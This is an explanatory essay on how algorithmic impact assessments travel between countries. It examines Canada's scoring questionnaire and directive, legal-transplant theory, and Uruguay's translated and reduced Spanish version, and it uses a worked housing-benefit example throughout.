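# What is lost when algorithmic impact assessments are copied from one country to another

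## What an algorithmic impact assessment is, and what it means to transplant one

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of the likely effects of an automated decision system. A public body carries it out before using the system and repeats it when the system changes. An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes official decisions about people or helps officials make them, such as a program that ranks visa applications or picks tax returns for audit. In 2019, Canada's federal government made these assessments compulsory for its departments, which complete them through an online questionnaire. Other governments have since copied the questionnaire, adapted it, or written their own assessments under the same name.

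A ministry with a good translator can have another government's questions in its own language within weeks, but it must bring over more than the questions for the assessment to have any effect. If no rule requires officials to complete the questionnaire, one benefits office may answer every question while the next ignores it. If a high score has no consequences, an official can file the form and launch the software anyway. A claimant who later loses money may never learn that the form exists.

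### Where the idea came from

Governments wrote impact assessments long before they bought decision software. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe how a proposed project would affect the human environment. Privacy assessments extended the method to personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that plans risky processing of personal data to assess it first, and to consult the data protection authority if it finds the risk high.

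Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drew on all of these to propose a procedure for public agencies. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre that studies the social effects of AI, when American police forces, courts and schools were using scoring software that hardly anyone outside could examine. They found the European data protection assessment inadequate as a model because organisations do not share it with the public, it has no built-in role for outside researchers, and it gives individuals no procedure for contesting a system.

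Under the proposal by Reisman and colleagues, an agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system, even if it believes it has none, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable. A very broad definition would cover even a spell-checker used on meeting notes, while one limited to profiling individuals would miss policing software that predicts crime by location. The agency then discloses each system it has or wants, assesses it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects, and explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running (within six months, for example). The public comments on all of this. Anyone who thinks the agency hid a system or assessed it badly can go to an oversight body or a court if the agency does not fix the problem, and Reisman and colleagues wanted such a challenge to be able to stop the system.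 The agency repeats the process about every two years, with a light update if little has changed.

The timing is deliberate because an agency can still insist, before it signs a contract, that the vendor waive trade secrecy over test results. Gifts and grants count as well as purchases because of cases like New Orleans, where the company Palantir gave the police its analytics platform for free, so the city council had less visibility into it. After reporters exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

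The proposal applies the same procedure to every system that meets its definition, without scores or grades. The procedure needs people who understand the software, and in 2018 agencies did not always have them. When students at the University of Maryland sent records requests about criminal risk-assessment software to all fifty states, they sometimes had to explain to the officials handling the requests what such software was. Reisman and colleagues hoped that doing assessments would build expertise inside agencies. They also warned that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggested that governments pay for an independent oversight body. A country that copies the steps without the budget is therefore adopting a procedure that its designers already thought would struggle.

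### The parts of an assessment

Suppose a welfare office buys software to sort claims for housing benefit. The program queues straightforward claims for immediate payment and sends the rest to staff for checking. It never refuses anyone, but a claimant in the slow queue may wait six weeks for the rent money. If people with irregular earnings land there more often than others, the delay falls on those least able to bear it. A full algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) of this program has seven parts, any of which can be lost when another country copies the assessment.

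| Part | What it settles | For the benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which systems need an assessment at all | A rule limited to fully automatic decisions might exempt it, since staff still decide the harder claims |
| Risk categories | Which harms or uses the assessment covers | Loss of income probably appears; delay may not |
| Scoring and thresholds | How answers become a grade, and where heavier duties begin | Dependence on the benefit raises the score; regular checks by staff lower it |
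| Duties attached to each grade | What the office must do as a result | Tell claimants about the program, test it for bias, train staff to overrule it |
| Publication | Who can see the assessment | A tenants' charity can read it online |
| Outside review | Who checks the answers besides the office that gave them | A statistician from elsewhere tests the sorting on past claims |
| Sanction or court challenge | What happens if the assessment is missing, false or unfavourable | The office may not launch, or a claimant can ask a judge to intervene |

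Publication, outside review, sanctions and court challenges are *enforcement hooks*, which create consequences when an office skips the assessment, gives false answers or gets a bad result.

The choice of risk categories seems to affect what assessors notice. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students at an American university work in teams to assess an imaginary video chatbot. Each team used one of three existing questionnaires, from the Canadian government, a US federal council of chief information officers and Microsoft. Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their top concerns, and no one else did. Only the US government form contained a question about effects on children, and several students who used it came away worried about children. This was a single 80-minute class, and the researchers ran no significance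 tests, so it only hints that a borrowed list of harms comes with the gaps of the original. If many claimants speak a minority language and the foreign drafters never thought about language, nothing in the form will prompt the welfare office to consider it.

Scores are hard to transplant because their weights reflect one administration's judgement about its own programmes. In 2018 Corriveau, a government lawyer working on the Canadian assessment, described its design in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* while it was still a draft. Each answer adds or removes risk, and the total places the system on one of four levels, with requirements that increase with the level. Corriveau called scoring the project's greatest challenge at the time and judged neither of the two methods developed by then to be optimal. A ministry that copies the weights gets a number that looks exact,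 but it has no particular reason to think the thresholds for heavier requirements are right for its own benefits system.

These parts can appear in a binding instrument, which is a law, regulation or directive that its addressees must obey, or in guidance, charters and strategies, which advise. The wording can be nearly identical ("agencies shall assess", "agencies should assess"), but under the second version the welfare office can skip the assessment without breaking any rule. Guidance can still become a requirement in practice if a funder or a purchasing contract makes it a condition. Whether an office must do the assessment is a separate question from what happens if it doesn't, and a country can have a good answer to only one of them. For example, a directive may bind civil servants but give a claimant nothing to rely on in court, and a statute can order an assessment without naming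 anyone to check it.

### What to expect of a transplant

In comparative law, a *transplant* is a rule or tool that one legal system takes from another and either copies word for word or reworks. Comparative lawyers have disagreed about transplants for half a century.

The legal historian Alan Watson took an optimistic view of transplants. In *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, Watson (1993) argued that societies mostly borrow their laws and seldom develop them from their own experience. Most law therefore operates in a society very different from the one that made it, and works well enough there to last. The French civil code of 1804 supports this view. Napoleon's armies imposed it on much of Europe, but most countries kept it after his defeat, as Graziadei (2006) recounts in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*. The Dutch code of 1838 and the Italian code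 of 1865 were largely translations of it. On Watson's view, a translated AIA should spread quickly and take hold without much adaptation. One reason for caution is that many of the best examples of easy borrowing come from private law, such as contract and property, whereas an AIA constrains the state itself.

*On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) places legal rules on a scale from a carburettor, which a mechanic can easily move from one car to another, to a kidney, which a new body may reject. Kahn-Freund argued that climate, religion and custom, which Montesquieu had thought would tie laws to their homelands, mattered less than they once had. Even divorce law was by then moving from Australia and New Zealand to England. The remaining obstacle was the distribution of power: which institutions make decisions, and which organised groups can push them through or block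 them. In Kahn-Freund's view, lawmakers should ask how far a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that their own country does not share.

Kahn-Freund's examples came from Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which took much of its content from abroad. Its register of trade unions was partly based on Australia's, where unions register to gain access to the arbitration system. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, and the register did not work. Protection against unfair dismissal came from German law, with further rules from the United States for workers dismissed over union activity. He spoke of "dilution" here because courts in both countries could order the employer to take the worker back, while a British tribunal could only recommend it and raise the compensation if the employer refused.

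For an AIA, this predicts that questions and risk categories will be copied intact, because they take no power from a ministry. Dilution will appear first in provisions such as a regulator's veto over a launch or a citizen's right to sue, which take power from the bodies that would have to adopt them.

Pierre Legrand went further and denied that transplants happen at all. *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese version of his 1997 article, starts from the claim that a rule consists of words and their meaning. The meaning comes largely from the people who interpret the words, and their schooling, language and legal tradition shape them before they read the rule. When the words cross a border, new interpreters give them a new meaning, and the result is a different rule that looks the same. Another example from the French code supports this view. Graziadei notes that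 French lawyers developed a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) from one article, on damage by things in a person's custody. Dutch and Italian lawyers did not develop their versions of the article that way.

Legrand would expect the same AIA form to produce different conduct in another country. The Canadian draft included questions on procedural fairness. A Canadian lawyer associates that phrase with case law about notice, hearings and reasons. An official elsewhere, reading an accurate translation, may take it to mean that the file went through the proper channels.

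Watson replied that he and Legrand were largely talking at cross-purposes, since he had never held that a rule stays the same in its new home. A tomato seedling moved to different soil may flourish or wither, but it has still been transplanted. *Legal Transplants and Legal Development* (Mousourakis, 2013) takes a similar middle position. It argues that a rule's social setting matters, but that calling transplants impossible exaggerates cultural difference and contradicts the historical record. That seems right. Part of Legrand's argument is still useful, because one can check it by comparing completed assessments from two countries.

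Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, disliked the transplant metaphor for a different reason. A European consumer directive had put the continental idea of good faith into British contract law, where he argued it was acting as an irritant rather than being accepted or rejected. In his account, a foreign rule disturbs the law's existing ties with other parts of society and sets off a series of new and unexpected events. An imported AIA might lead vendors to redesign products to fall just outside the trigger, or departments to describe their software too vaguely for the published assessments to be useful. The idea is a weak guide to evidence because almost any surprise would seem to confirm it.

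Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, compared the effectiveness of legal institutions in 49 countries. How a country first received its law predicted effectiveness better than whether that law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Countries that had adapted the foreign law, or whose people already knew its basic principles, did better than countries with neither advantage. The proposed explanation is that people use and defend laws that make sense to them, and their demand keeps courts and lawyers working. The study found a correlation across whole legal orders, many of them received in the nineteenth century, so it applies only loosely to a single administrative form. Still, it suggests that an AIA should work better where officials rewrote it for local programmes, or where a country already had working privacy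 or environmental assessments, than where a ministry just published a faithful translation.

Research on development offers the most pessimistic prediction. In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) describe governments that gain legitimacy and funding by adopting the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, whether or not anything improves afterwards. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that have evolved to look like dangerous ones. It persists because lenders, donors and ranking bodies can see a new law or agency far more easily than they can see performance. They add that a weak organisation may fail if reformers give it tasks it cannot yet handle. An AIA is easy to mimic because a government can put a questionnaire on a website and report it to an international index without assessing any systems. Mimicry would produce many adopted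 texts, few completed assessments and no case in which an office changed or dropped its software because of one.

Watson would also predict that many countries would adopt AIA texts. Rapid spread fits the most hopeful and the least hopeful of these theories equally well, so counting the countries that "have" an AIA cannot distinguish between them. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which hooks made it into the borrowed version, how many assessments officials have completed and published, and whether a bad result has ever had consequences for a ministry.

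Frontier-model evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, before or after release. It raises the same questions because a state can copy the rule for which models need testing as easily as it can translate a questionnaire, but may still have no staff to run the tests, no access to the model and no power over the company that made it.

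## Canada: how answers to a questionnaire become legal duties

Canada's system combines an online questionnaire that turns a department's answers into a score with a directive that requires departments to complete the questionnaire and assigns duties based on the result. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, the committee of cabinet ministers that sets spending and management rules for federal departments. Its staff department, the Treasury Board Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020.

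### Which systems need an assessment

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under powers from Parliament or the Crown and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples such as letting someone into Canada, hiring a public servant, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

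This trigger depends on the decision and hardly at all on the technology. The directive's definition includes any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, and it mentions rules-based programs as well as neural networks. The housing-benefit software described earlier, which only sorts claims into a fast queue and a slow one, would need an AIA if a Canadian federal department ran it, but might not need one under a trigger that covered only AI.

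Systems in a test environment and systems from before the April 2020 cut-off do not need an AIA. The 2023 text also excludes the agents of Parliament, independent offices such as the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated AIA when a department significantly modifies a system that it acquired after the cut-off.

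### From answers to a level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (AIA) has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A team fills in the AIA at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the answers still describe the system it built.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
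| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The project questions cover the reasons for automating, the people the programme serves and whether it needs new legal authority. The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The data questions cover personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy.

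The data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and 8 for the type of decision, but none for anything else, would get 36% of the total and be rated Level II, or "moderate impact". No real system would score this way, because software that can seriously harm people nearly always uses personal data and gets points elsewhere. Still, the level mixes the harm a decision could do with other features of the project. The 2023 directive describes the levels by harm alone. For example, it describes Level IV decisions as those that often have irreversible and perpetual effects. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed adding the technology, the people affected and the sensitivity of the data to these descriptions, which would bring them closer to what the score includes.

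The department may deduct 15% from the raw impact score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its 77-point maximum, which means 62 points or more. The current score (the raw score after any deduction), as a percentage of 169, then determines the level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%.

Suppose the housing-benefit software has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169. With 61 mitigation points, the score stays at 53%, which is Level III. If the team earns one more point, perhaps by consulting someone it had left out, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45% and Level II.

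A team with 20 mitigation points thus gets the same treatment as one with 61, and a team with 62 gets the same treatment as one with all 77. The deduction changes the level only for raw scores just above a boundary, which means 44 to 49, 87 to 99, and 129 to 149, give or take a point or two for rounding. At other scores, it lowers the number but leaves the duties unchanged. The mitigation questions also cover some measures that the directive already requires, such as a way for people to challenge a decision, so a team can apparently earn points for things it has to do anyway.

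### What each level requires

Appendix C of the directive translates the level into duties. In the 2023 version, the main ones are as follows.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice that the department uses the system | Notice, plus published documentation of how the system works | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
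| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. From Level II upwards, it must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. Training requirements rise from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers when it conceives the project, test for bias, monitor outcomes and offer people whatever recourse is available.

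In the housing-benefit example, one mitigation point decides whether a person has to make the final decision and whether the deputy head has to approve the launch. Without that point, the department must also publish documentation, send staff on training courses and plan for system failure. At either level, it would owe claimants a notice and need one expert reviewer. The duty to give an individual explanation arises when a decision denies a benefit or service, and this software only delays payment, so a claimant in the slow queue who waited six weeks for rent money would probably have no right to be told why.

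### When the team does not know the answer

The guidance tells teams to answer every question so that the score is accurate. If they don't know an answer, it tells them to select the option with the lowest score.

Suppose the same software has a raw score of 90 and too little mitigation for the deduction. Ten of those points come from questions about training data, but the vendor has never told the department where the data came from. If the team chooses the lowest-scoring answers, the score drops to 80, and the software moves from 53% and Level III to 47% and Level II, even though the software hasn't changed. So it seems that a poorly informed team may incur fewer duties than a well-informed one with the same system. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and finding out how often it happens would require comparing real assessments with the facts behind them.

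There are some safeguards. In the mitigation section, the same rule can keep the impact score higher, because the lowest option there earns no credit. A team can also fill in missing answers when it repeats the AIA before launch, and it should have documents ready on request. The best protection is peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) has reviewers begin by checking the answers to confirm the impact level. If the AIA needs updating, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. But peer review starts at Level II, so if unknown answers lower a Level II system to Level I, the directive doesn't require anyone outside the team to check them.

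The rule looks more dangerous when another country copies it. A ministry that buys a closed foreign product and employs no statisticians will probably have more unknown answers than a Canadian department, so copying the rule exactly would tend to give its systems lower impact levels.

### What makes a department comply

The duty to complete the questionnaire comes from a Treasury Board directive, a formal instruction that departments must follow, rather than from the questionnaire itself. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* traces this duty to the Financial Administration Act, under which the Treasury Board issues the directive. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who wrote the review, worked on the Secretariat's own data and AI policy team, but their report did not represent the government's official view. The policy above the directive holds each deputy head accountable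 for the responsible use of automated systems. The directive makes a named official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for completing and publishing the algorithmic impact assessment and carrying out the duties that follow.

The consequences of ignoring these duties can range from persuasion, such as offers of training, to financial penalties for individuals and limits on a department's authority. By the third review, in 2022–23, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. Officials may still take the threat seriously because the Treasury Board also influences their budgets, but no case had shown that they do.

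Departments must publish the final AIA in English and French on the Open Government Portal, a federal website for data and documents. When they use proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it, and to have outsiders do so, for an audit, an investigation or a court case. Reisman and colleagues had wanted agencies to secure a similar right before signing a contract. A ministry in another country may find this one of the harder terms to reproduce, because a vendor has less reason to accept it from a small customer.

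The peer reviewers are less independent than the term suggests. The department chooses them and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. Under the guide, reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience and should preferably come from outside the department. The department can also publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review, and it writes the summary itself in consultation with the reviewer.

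A Canadian team also has a lot of help. The guidance directs it to the department's privacy office, legal unit and diversity specialists, and to the Secretariat, which helps departments interpret the questions. Bitar and colleagues also mention a list of more than 100 prequalified AI vendors that should be able to meet the directive's requirements. Most of these government roles existed before AIAs did. In a country without a working privacy office, a team answering the same question about privacy safeguards would have nobody to ask.

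Someone affected by a federal decision can generally ask the Federal Court to review it, and the court can set the decision aside if the procedure was unfair or the reasoning unreasonable. Under Canadian law, officials owe people more procedural fairness when a decision is more important, and the directive similarly increases officials' duties with the impact level. A notice or explanation under the directive may give an applicant material for a court case. However, the directive contains no right to sue over a missing or careless AIA, and its penalties apply only within government. The claimant's protection comes mainly from ordinary administrative law, which applied to federal decisions long before 2019 and would still apply without the questionnaire.

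### How it has worked at home

By the third review, departments had published five AIAs. Bitar and colleagues thought the number was low because the directive covered only newer systems, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or understood which projects it covered.

The Open Government Portal has since listed more assessments, covering privately sponsored refugee applications (December 2022), veterans' disability benefits (January 2024), facial recognition for passports (August 2025) and study-permit extensions (November 2025). So departments do use the assessment tool for decisions that matter to people.

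Late assessments are harder to count because, before the 2023 revision, the directive was unclear about when departments had to publish. Bitar and colleagues found that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance. A department that posted its AIA months after launching a system may not have broken any clear rule.

Missing assessments are harder still to count, although a second public record now helps a little. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 institutions. They counted the systems by user, status, developer and use of personal data, then coded the descriptions for information about data, decision-making and the human work around the software. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% in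 development. About 86% were for internal use, and 24% of entries did not specify their data. The descriptions focus on speed and efficiency, and rarely explain how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise errors. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes the systems visible but gives people no way to contest anything. They relied on the government's own descriptions, so the study cannot show how well any system works, and another team might have coded some entries differently.

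Many of the 409 entries in the register are chatbots, transcription tools and document search, which make no decisions about people, so subtracting the published AIAs from 409 would not give the number missing. Internal use doesn't exempt a system from the directive, though. The border agency's tool for scoring the risk of courier packages has internal users, but the people waiting for the packages may have an interest in the result. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include the system's purpose, data and vendor, but not its impact level, so anyone looking for missing assessments would have to work through the register one system at a time.

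One system in the register shows what Level I means for the people affected. The employment department uses machine learning to find employment insurance cases where a recalculation would not change anything, so that officers can concentrate on active claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. The form lists "None" under the requirements for peer review, gender-based analysis and notice. The department says officers will do the recalculation if a client asks about their file. That is a real safeguard, but without a duty of notice, a client whom the model has wrongly passed over may not know to ask.

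The most detailed study of a single assessment concerns visitor visas. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves eligibility in some of the simpler ones. Officers make every refusal, without seeing the sorting rules or the system's analysis. As in the housing-benefit example, the software still influences who waits. The Open Government Portal lists the system's AIA as released in January 2022.

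*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares this AIA and its peer review with about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada. The AIA places the system at Level II and rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favourable decisions. The AIA describes bias tests, audit trails and change logs, but repeatedly notes that many of these documents are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, so the form has little room for context.

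The applicants posted mostly about other things, such as how much money in the bank would satisfy an officer, how long they had been waiting, and whether a US visa would speed things up. One applicant, pregnant and due in November, wanted her parents there to support her and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the official documents and these accounts. Applicants cannot see how officers reach decisions, even though the AIA describes the algorithm as easy to explain. Their experience depends heavily on nationality and travel history, while the documents describe one uniform procedure. Waiting also disrupts jobs and families in ways that the impact assessment largely leaves out.

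The Reddit evidence is limited. People who post about visas are probably more worried than those who don't, and only about 5% of the posts fell into the three topic clusters specific to visitor visas. The posts also don't show that the sorting system caused any particular delay or refusal. The finding about the form is more solid because it doesn't depend on what Reddit users believe. A department can answer the questions properly, get a moderate score and still leave out the effect that applicants talk about most.

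In its peer review, Canada's National Research Council, a federal research agency, praised the model's decision tree for transparency but also recommended experiments with more complex models. The immigration department kept the simpler type because it was easier to explain. The department might have preferred it anyway, but its choice of explainability over complexity is at least documented.

Another gap is that the directive may not cover older tools such as Chinook, which the same department has used since 2018 to condense visa files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers have complained of generic refusals that seem disconnected from the evidence. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. The directive's definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that assists an official's judgement, but Chinook may still be exempt because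 the directive covers only systems from after April 2020. This cut-off spares departments a backlog of assessments while also exempting software that may process applications for years.

### Ottawa's revisions

The Secretariat has changed the rules in response to several of these criticisms. Bitar and colleagues found in the third review that the directive did not cover internal services, so it did not protect public servants when departments used AI in hiring. It also required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one, and departments did not have to publish peer reviews. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the resulting changes in 2023. The amended directive covered internal services, listed what an explanation must contain, and required departments to publish both the AIA and the peer review (or a summary of it) before launch.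 It also required them to test the underlying model for bias as well as the data.

The fourth review began in 2024 and paid more attention to whether departments were complying. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible official approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The changes would also end the exclusion of agents of Parliament, require departments to record complaints and cases where staff overrule the system, and make notice compulsory even at Level I, which would help the employment insurance clients. One proposal would loosen the rules by dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that no other federal source code was subject to it.

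The fourth review also suggested a separate directive listing unacceptable uses, including emotion recognition and scoring people on their social behaviour. This would be a considerable change, because the 2023 directive bans nothing outright. A department can launch even a Level IV system if it meets the duties and the Treasury Board agrees.

The Secretariat updated the directive in summer 2025, as the advertising trade body IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* noted. The update appears to have kept some of the compliance measures. The current AIA guidance requires departments to approve each assessment as well as review and update it, and it cites a second reporting requirement that the 2023 text did not have. It is too early to know whether more paperwork will produce better assessments, or whether the Secretariat will act when a summary is missing.

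The questionnaire has grown over the same period. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version, had around 57 questions. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 85, with 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation, and there are now 106. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, reported that the designers had also changed the scoring and that the team in charge calls the AIA a work in progress. A foreign government that copied the form once would have to keep copying it to benefit from these changes.

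### What the directive leaves to others

The directive binds only federal institutions. A Canadian bank that bought the same sorting software as the benefits office would have no duties under it. The government tried to regulate AI in the private sector with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Part 3 of Bill C-27, but AIDA lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving AI Regulation in Canada*, call it the country's most ambitious attempt at a general AI law. The government tabled a new privacy bill, C-36, in June 2026.

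The online version of the questionnaire has an MIT License, a permissive open-source licence that lets anyone reuse it for free. On its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, the Government of Canada welcomes reuse outside the federal government with suitable attribution. Uruguay and Mexico have adapted the questionnaire in Spanish.

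## Uruguay and Mexico: the Canadian questionnaire in Spanish

In early 2022, Uruguay and Mexico were the only governments in Latin America and the Caribbean with guidelines for assessing the impact of algorithms in public administration, according to OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022). The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and CAF is Latin America's development bank. Both governments borrowed from Canada. Mexico worked from a Canadian draft in 2018. Uruguay translated the Canadian software in 2019 and published a separate list of questions in 2020.

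### Uruguay's translated software

Agesic, Uruguay's digital government agency, registered a program called AIA-uruguay so that others could reuse it. The program runs a survey, weights the answers and displays the results. The registration form, *Formulario para nueva solución*, lists the Government of Canada as the developer, describes the Uruguayan changes as mainly translation into Spanish, and links to the Canadian project's wiki for further documentation.

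The Canadian code makes it easy to translate the questionnaire without thinking about the scoring. The Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, the code's public page, explains that the internal name of each answer ends in its weight. For example, a "Yes" named "item1-3" adds three points, and a "No" named "item2-0" adds none. The code stores the displayed text separately, so a translator can replace "Yes" with "Sí" and the answer still adds three points. If Uruguay's changes were mainly translation, its version presumably scored Uruguayan systems with weights that Canadian officials had chosen for Canadian programmes. The Canadian results page also directs users to their duties under the Treasury Board's directive, which does not apply in Uruguay.

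It isn't clear that anyone used the program. On the registration form, Agesic entered a dash in the field for how long the software has been in production.

In October 2020, Agesic issued version 0.1 of a written guide, *Preguntas para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)*. EIA is also the abbreviation of the Canadian tool's French name, *étude d'impact algorithmique*. A web edition, *Guía para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)*, followed in November with the same questions and an email address for queries. Neither edition has weights, a total score, impact levels or duties. Canada's scoring therefore seems to have reached Uruguay with the software and been dropped a year later, when Agesic turned the questions into a written guide. Agesic may have decided that Canadian weights made no sense for Uruguayan programmes, which would have been reasonable,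 but it didn't replace them with its own.

### What the guide kept

Uruguay's guide has 48 questions, compared with around 60 in Canada's 2019 tool. Most of the Uruguayan questions need only a yes or no, and teams have to justify just two of their answers. They also write a project description of about 300 words.

Half of the 48 questions concern data quality and procedural fairness. They cover whether the team has a documented process for testing data for bias, whether an audit trail records every recommendation, whether staff can override the system and whether people can contest a decision. A team that took these questions seriously would learn a lot about its own software.

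Some of the answers still reflect the Canadian levels. In the 2019 directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described the effects of Level I decisions as reversible, Level II as likely reversible, Level III as difficult to reverse and Level IV as irreversible. Agesic offers the same four answers in the same order, but choosing "irreversible" has no consequences for the team.

| Subject | Canada's directive and tool, 2019–2020 | Uruguay's guide, 2020 |
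|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Systems that use machine learning |
| Reversibility and duration | Part of the description of each level | Kept, with four possible answers each |
| Health and well-being | Graded from little or no impact to very high | Kept, with the same four grades |
| Rights | Graded the same way | No graded question, though privacy and recourse appear among the safeguards |
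| Economic interests | Graded the same way | A type of decision to tick, with no grade |
| Ecosystems | Graded the same way | Absent |
| Data quality, audit trail, recourse | Included, with effects on the score | Kept, without a score |

The biggest loss is in the risk categories. Canada grades four kinds of effect, but Agesic asks for a grade on only one of them, health and well-being. It may have cut the other three, or it may have worked from an early Canadian questionnaire that handled them differently. A Uruguayan team can record that its software makes decisions about subsidies, but the guide has no question about how badly losing a subsidy would affect someone. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the decisions have a high social impact.

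The range of systems that trigger an assessment also became narrower. The guide's cover refers to automated decision systems in general, but its introduction describes it as a model for analysing systems that use machine learning. A benefits office whose software follows fixed rules could reasonably conclude that the guide does not apply to it.

The Uruguayan guide seems to mistranslate one question. Canadian departments use a method called Gender-Based Analysis Plus, which *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye 2024) explains covers age, disability, ethnicity, language and economic status as well as gender. The Uruguayan guide asks whether the team will carry out a gender-based analysis *además de los datos*, "in addition to the data", which makes little sense. A translator probably took "Plus" for an ordinary word instead of part of the method's name. A Uruguayan team would then be prompted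 to consider gender but not disability or language. Legrand expected new readers to change the meaning of a borrowed rule, but here the meaning was probably lost in translation, before any official read the question.

The guide also has no space for the name of the responsible official. A newer Government of Canada form begins with the version of the assessment, the respondent and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. If a Uruguayan assessment were careless, the document would not show whom to ask about it.

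### One benefits program, two forms

Suppose a Canadian department and a Uruguayan agency both buy the housing-benefit software described earlier. Canada's 2019 directive covered systems that make or recommend a decision about a client. It would probably cover this software, since putting a claim in the fast queue amounts to recommending payment. Suppose also that the software scores Level II in Canada and uses machine learning, so the Uruguayan guide fits it too.

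The Uruguayan team ticks "backlog" as its reason for automating, and "economic interests" and "social assistance" as the types of decision. It answers that the effects are probably reversible, because late payments eventually arrive, and that some may last for months. If someone on the team thinks of a claimant who can't pay the rent, they may rate the effect on well-being as moderate and explain why. The team adds that claimants can appeal. It has then finished the questionnaire, although Agesic considers it "desirable" for everyone involved to meet and discuss the answers.

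| | Canada, 2019 directive, Level II | Uruguay, 2020 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the assessment | Compulsory before the system goes into production | Voluntary |
| Publishing it | Compulsory | No duty |
| Telling claimants about the software | Plain-language notice | No duty |
| Outside review | At least one expert, or specifications published in a peer-reviewed journal | No duty |
| Testing for bias | Compulsory before launch | A question about whether the team has a documented process |
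| Explaining refusals | Explanation with each refusal | A question about whether the system can list its reasons |
| Ignoring all of this | The Treasury Board can impose consequences | Nothing happens |

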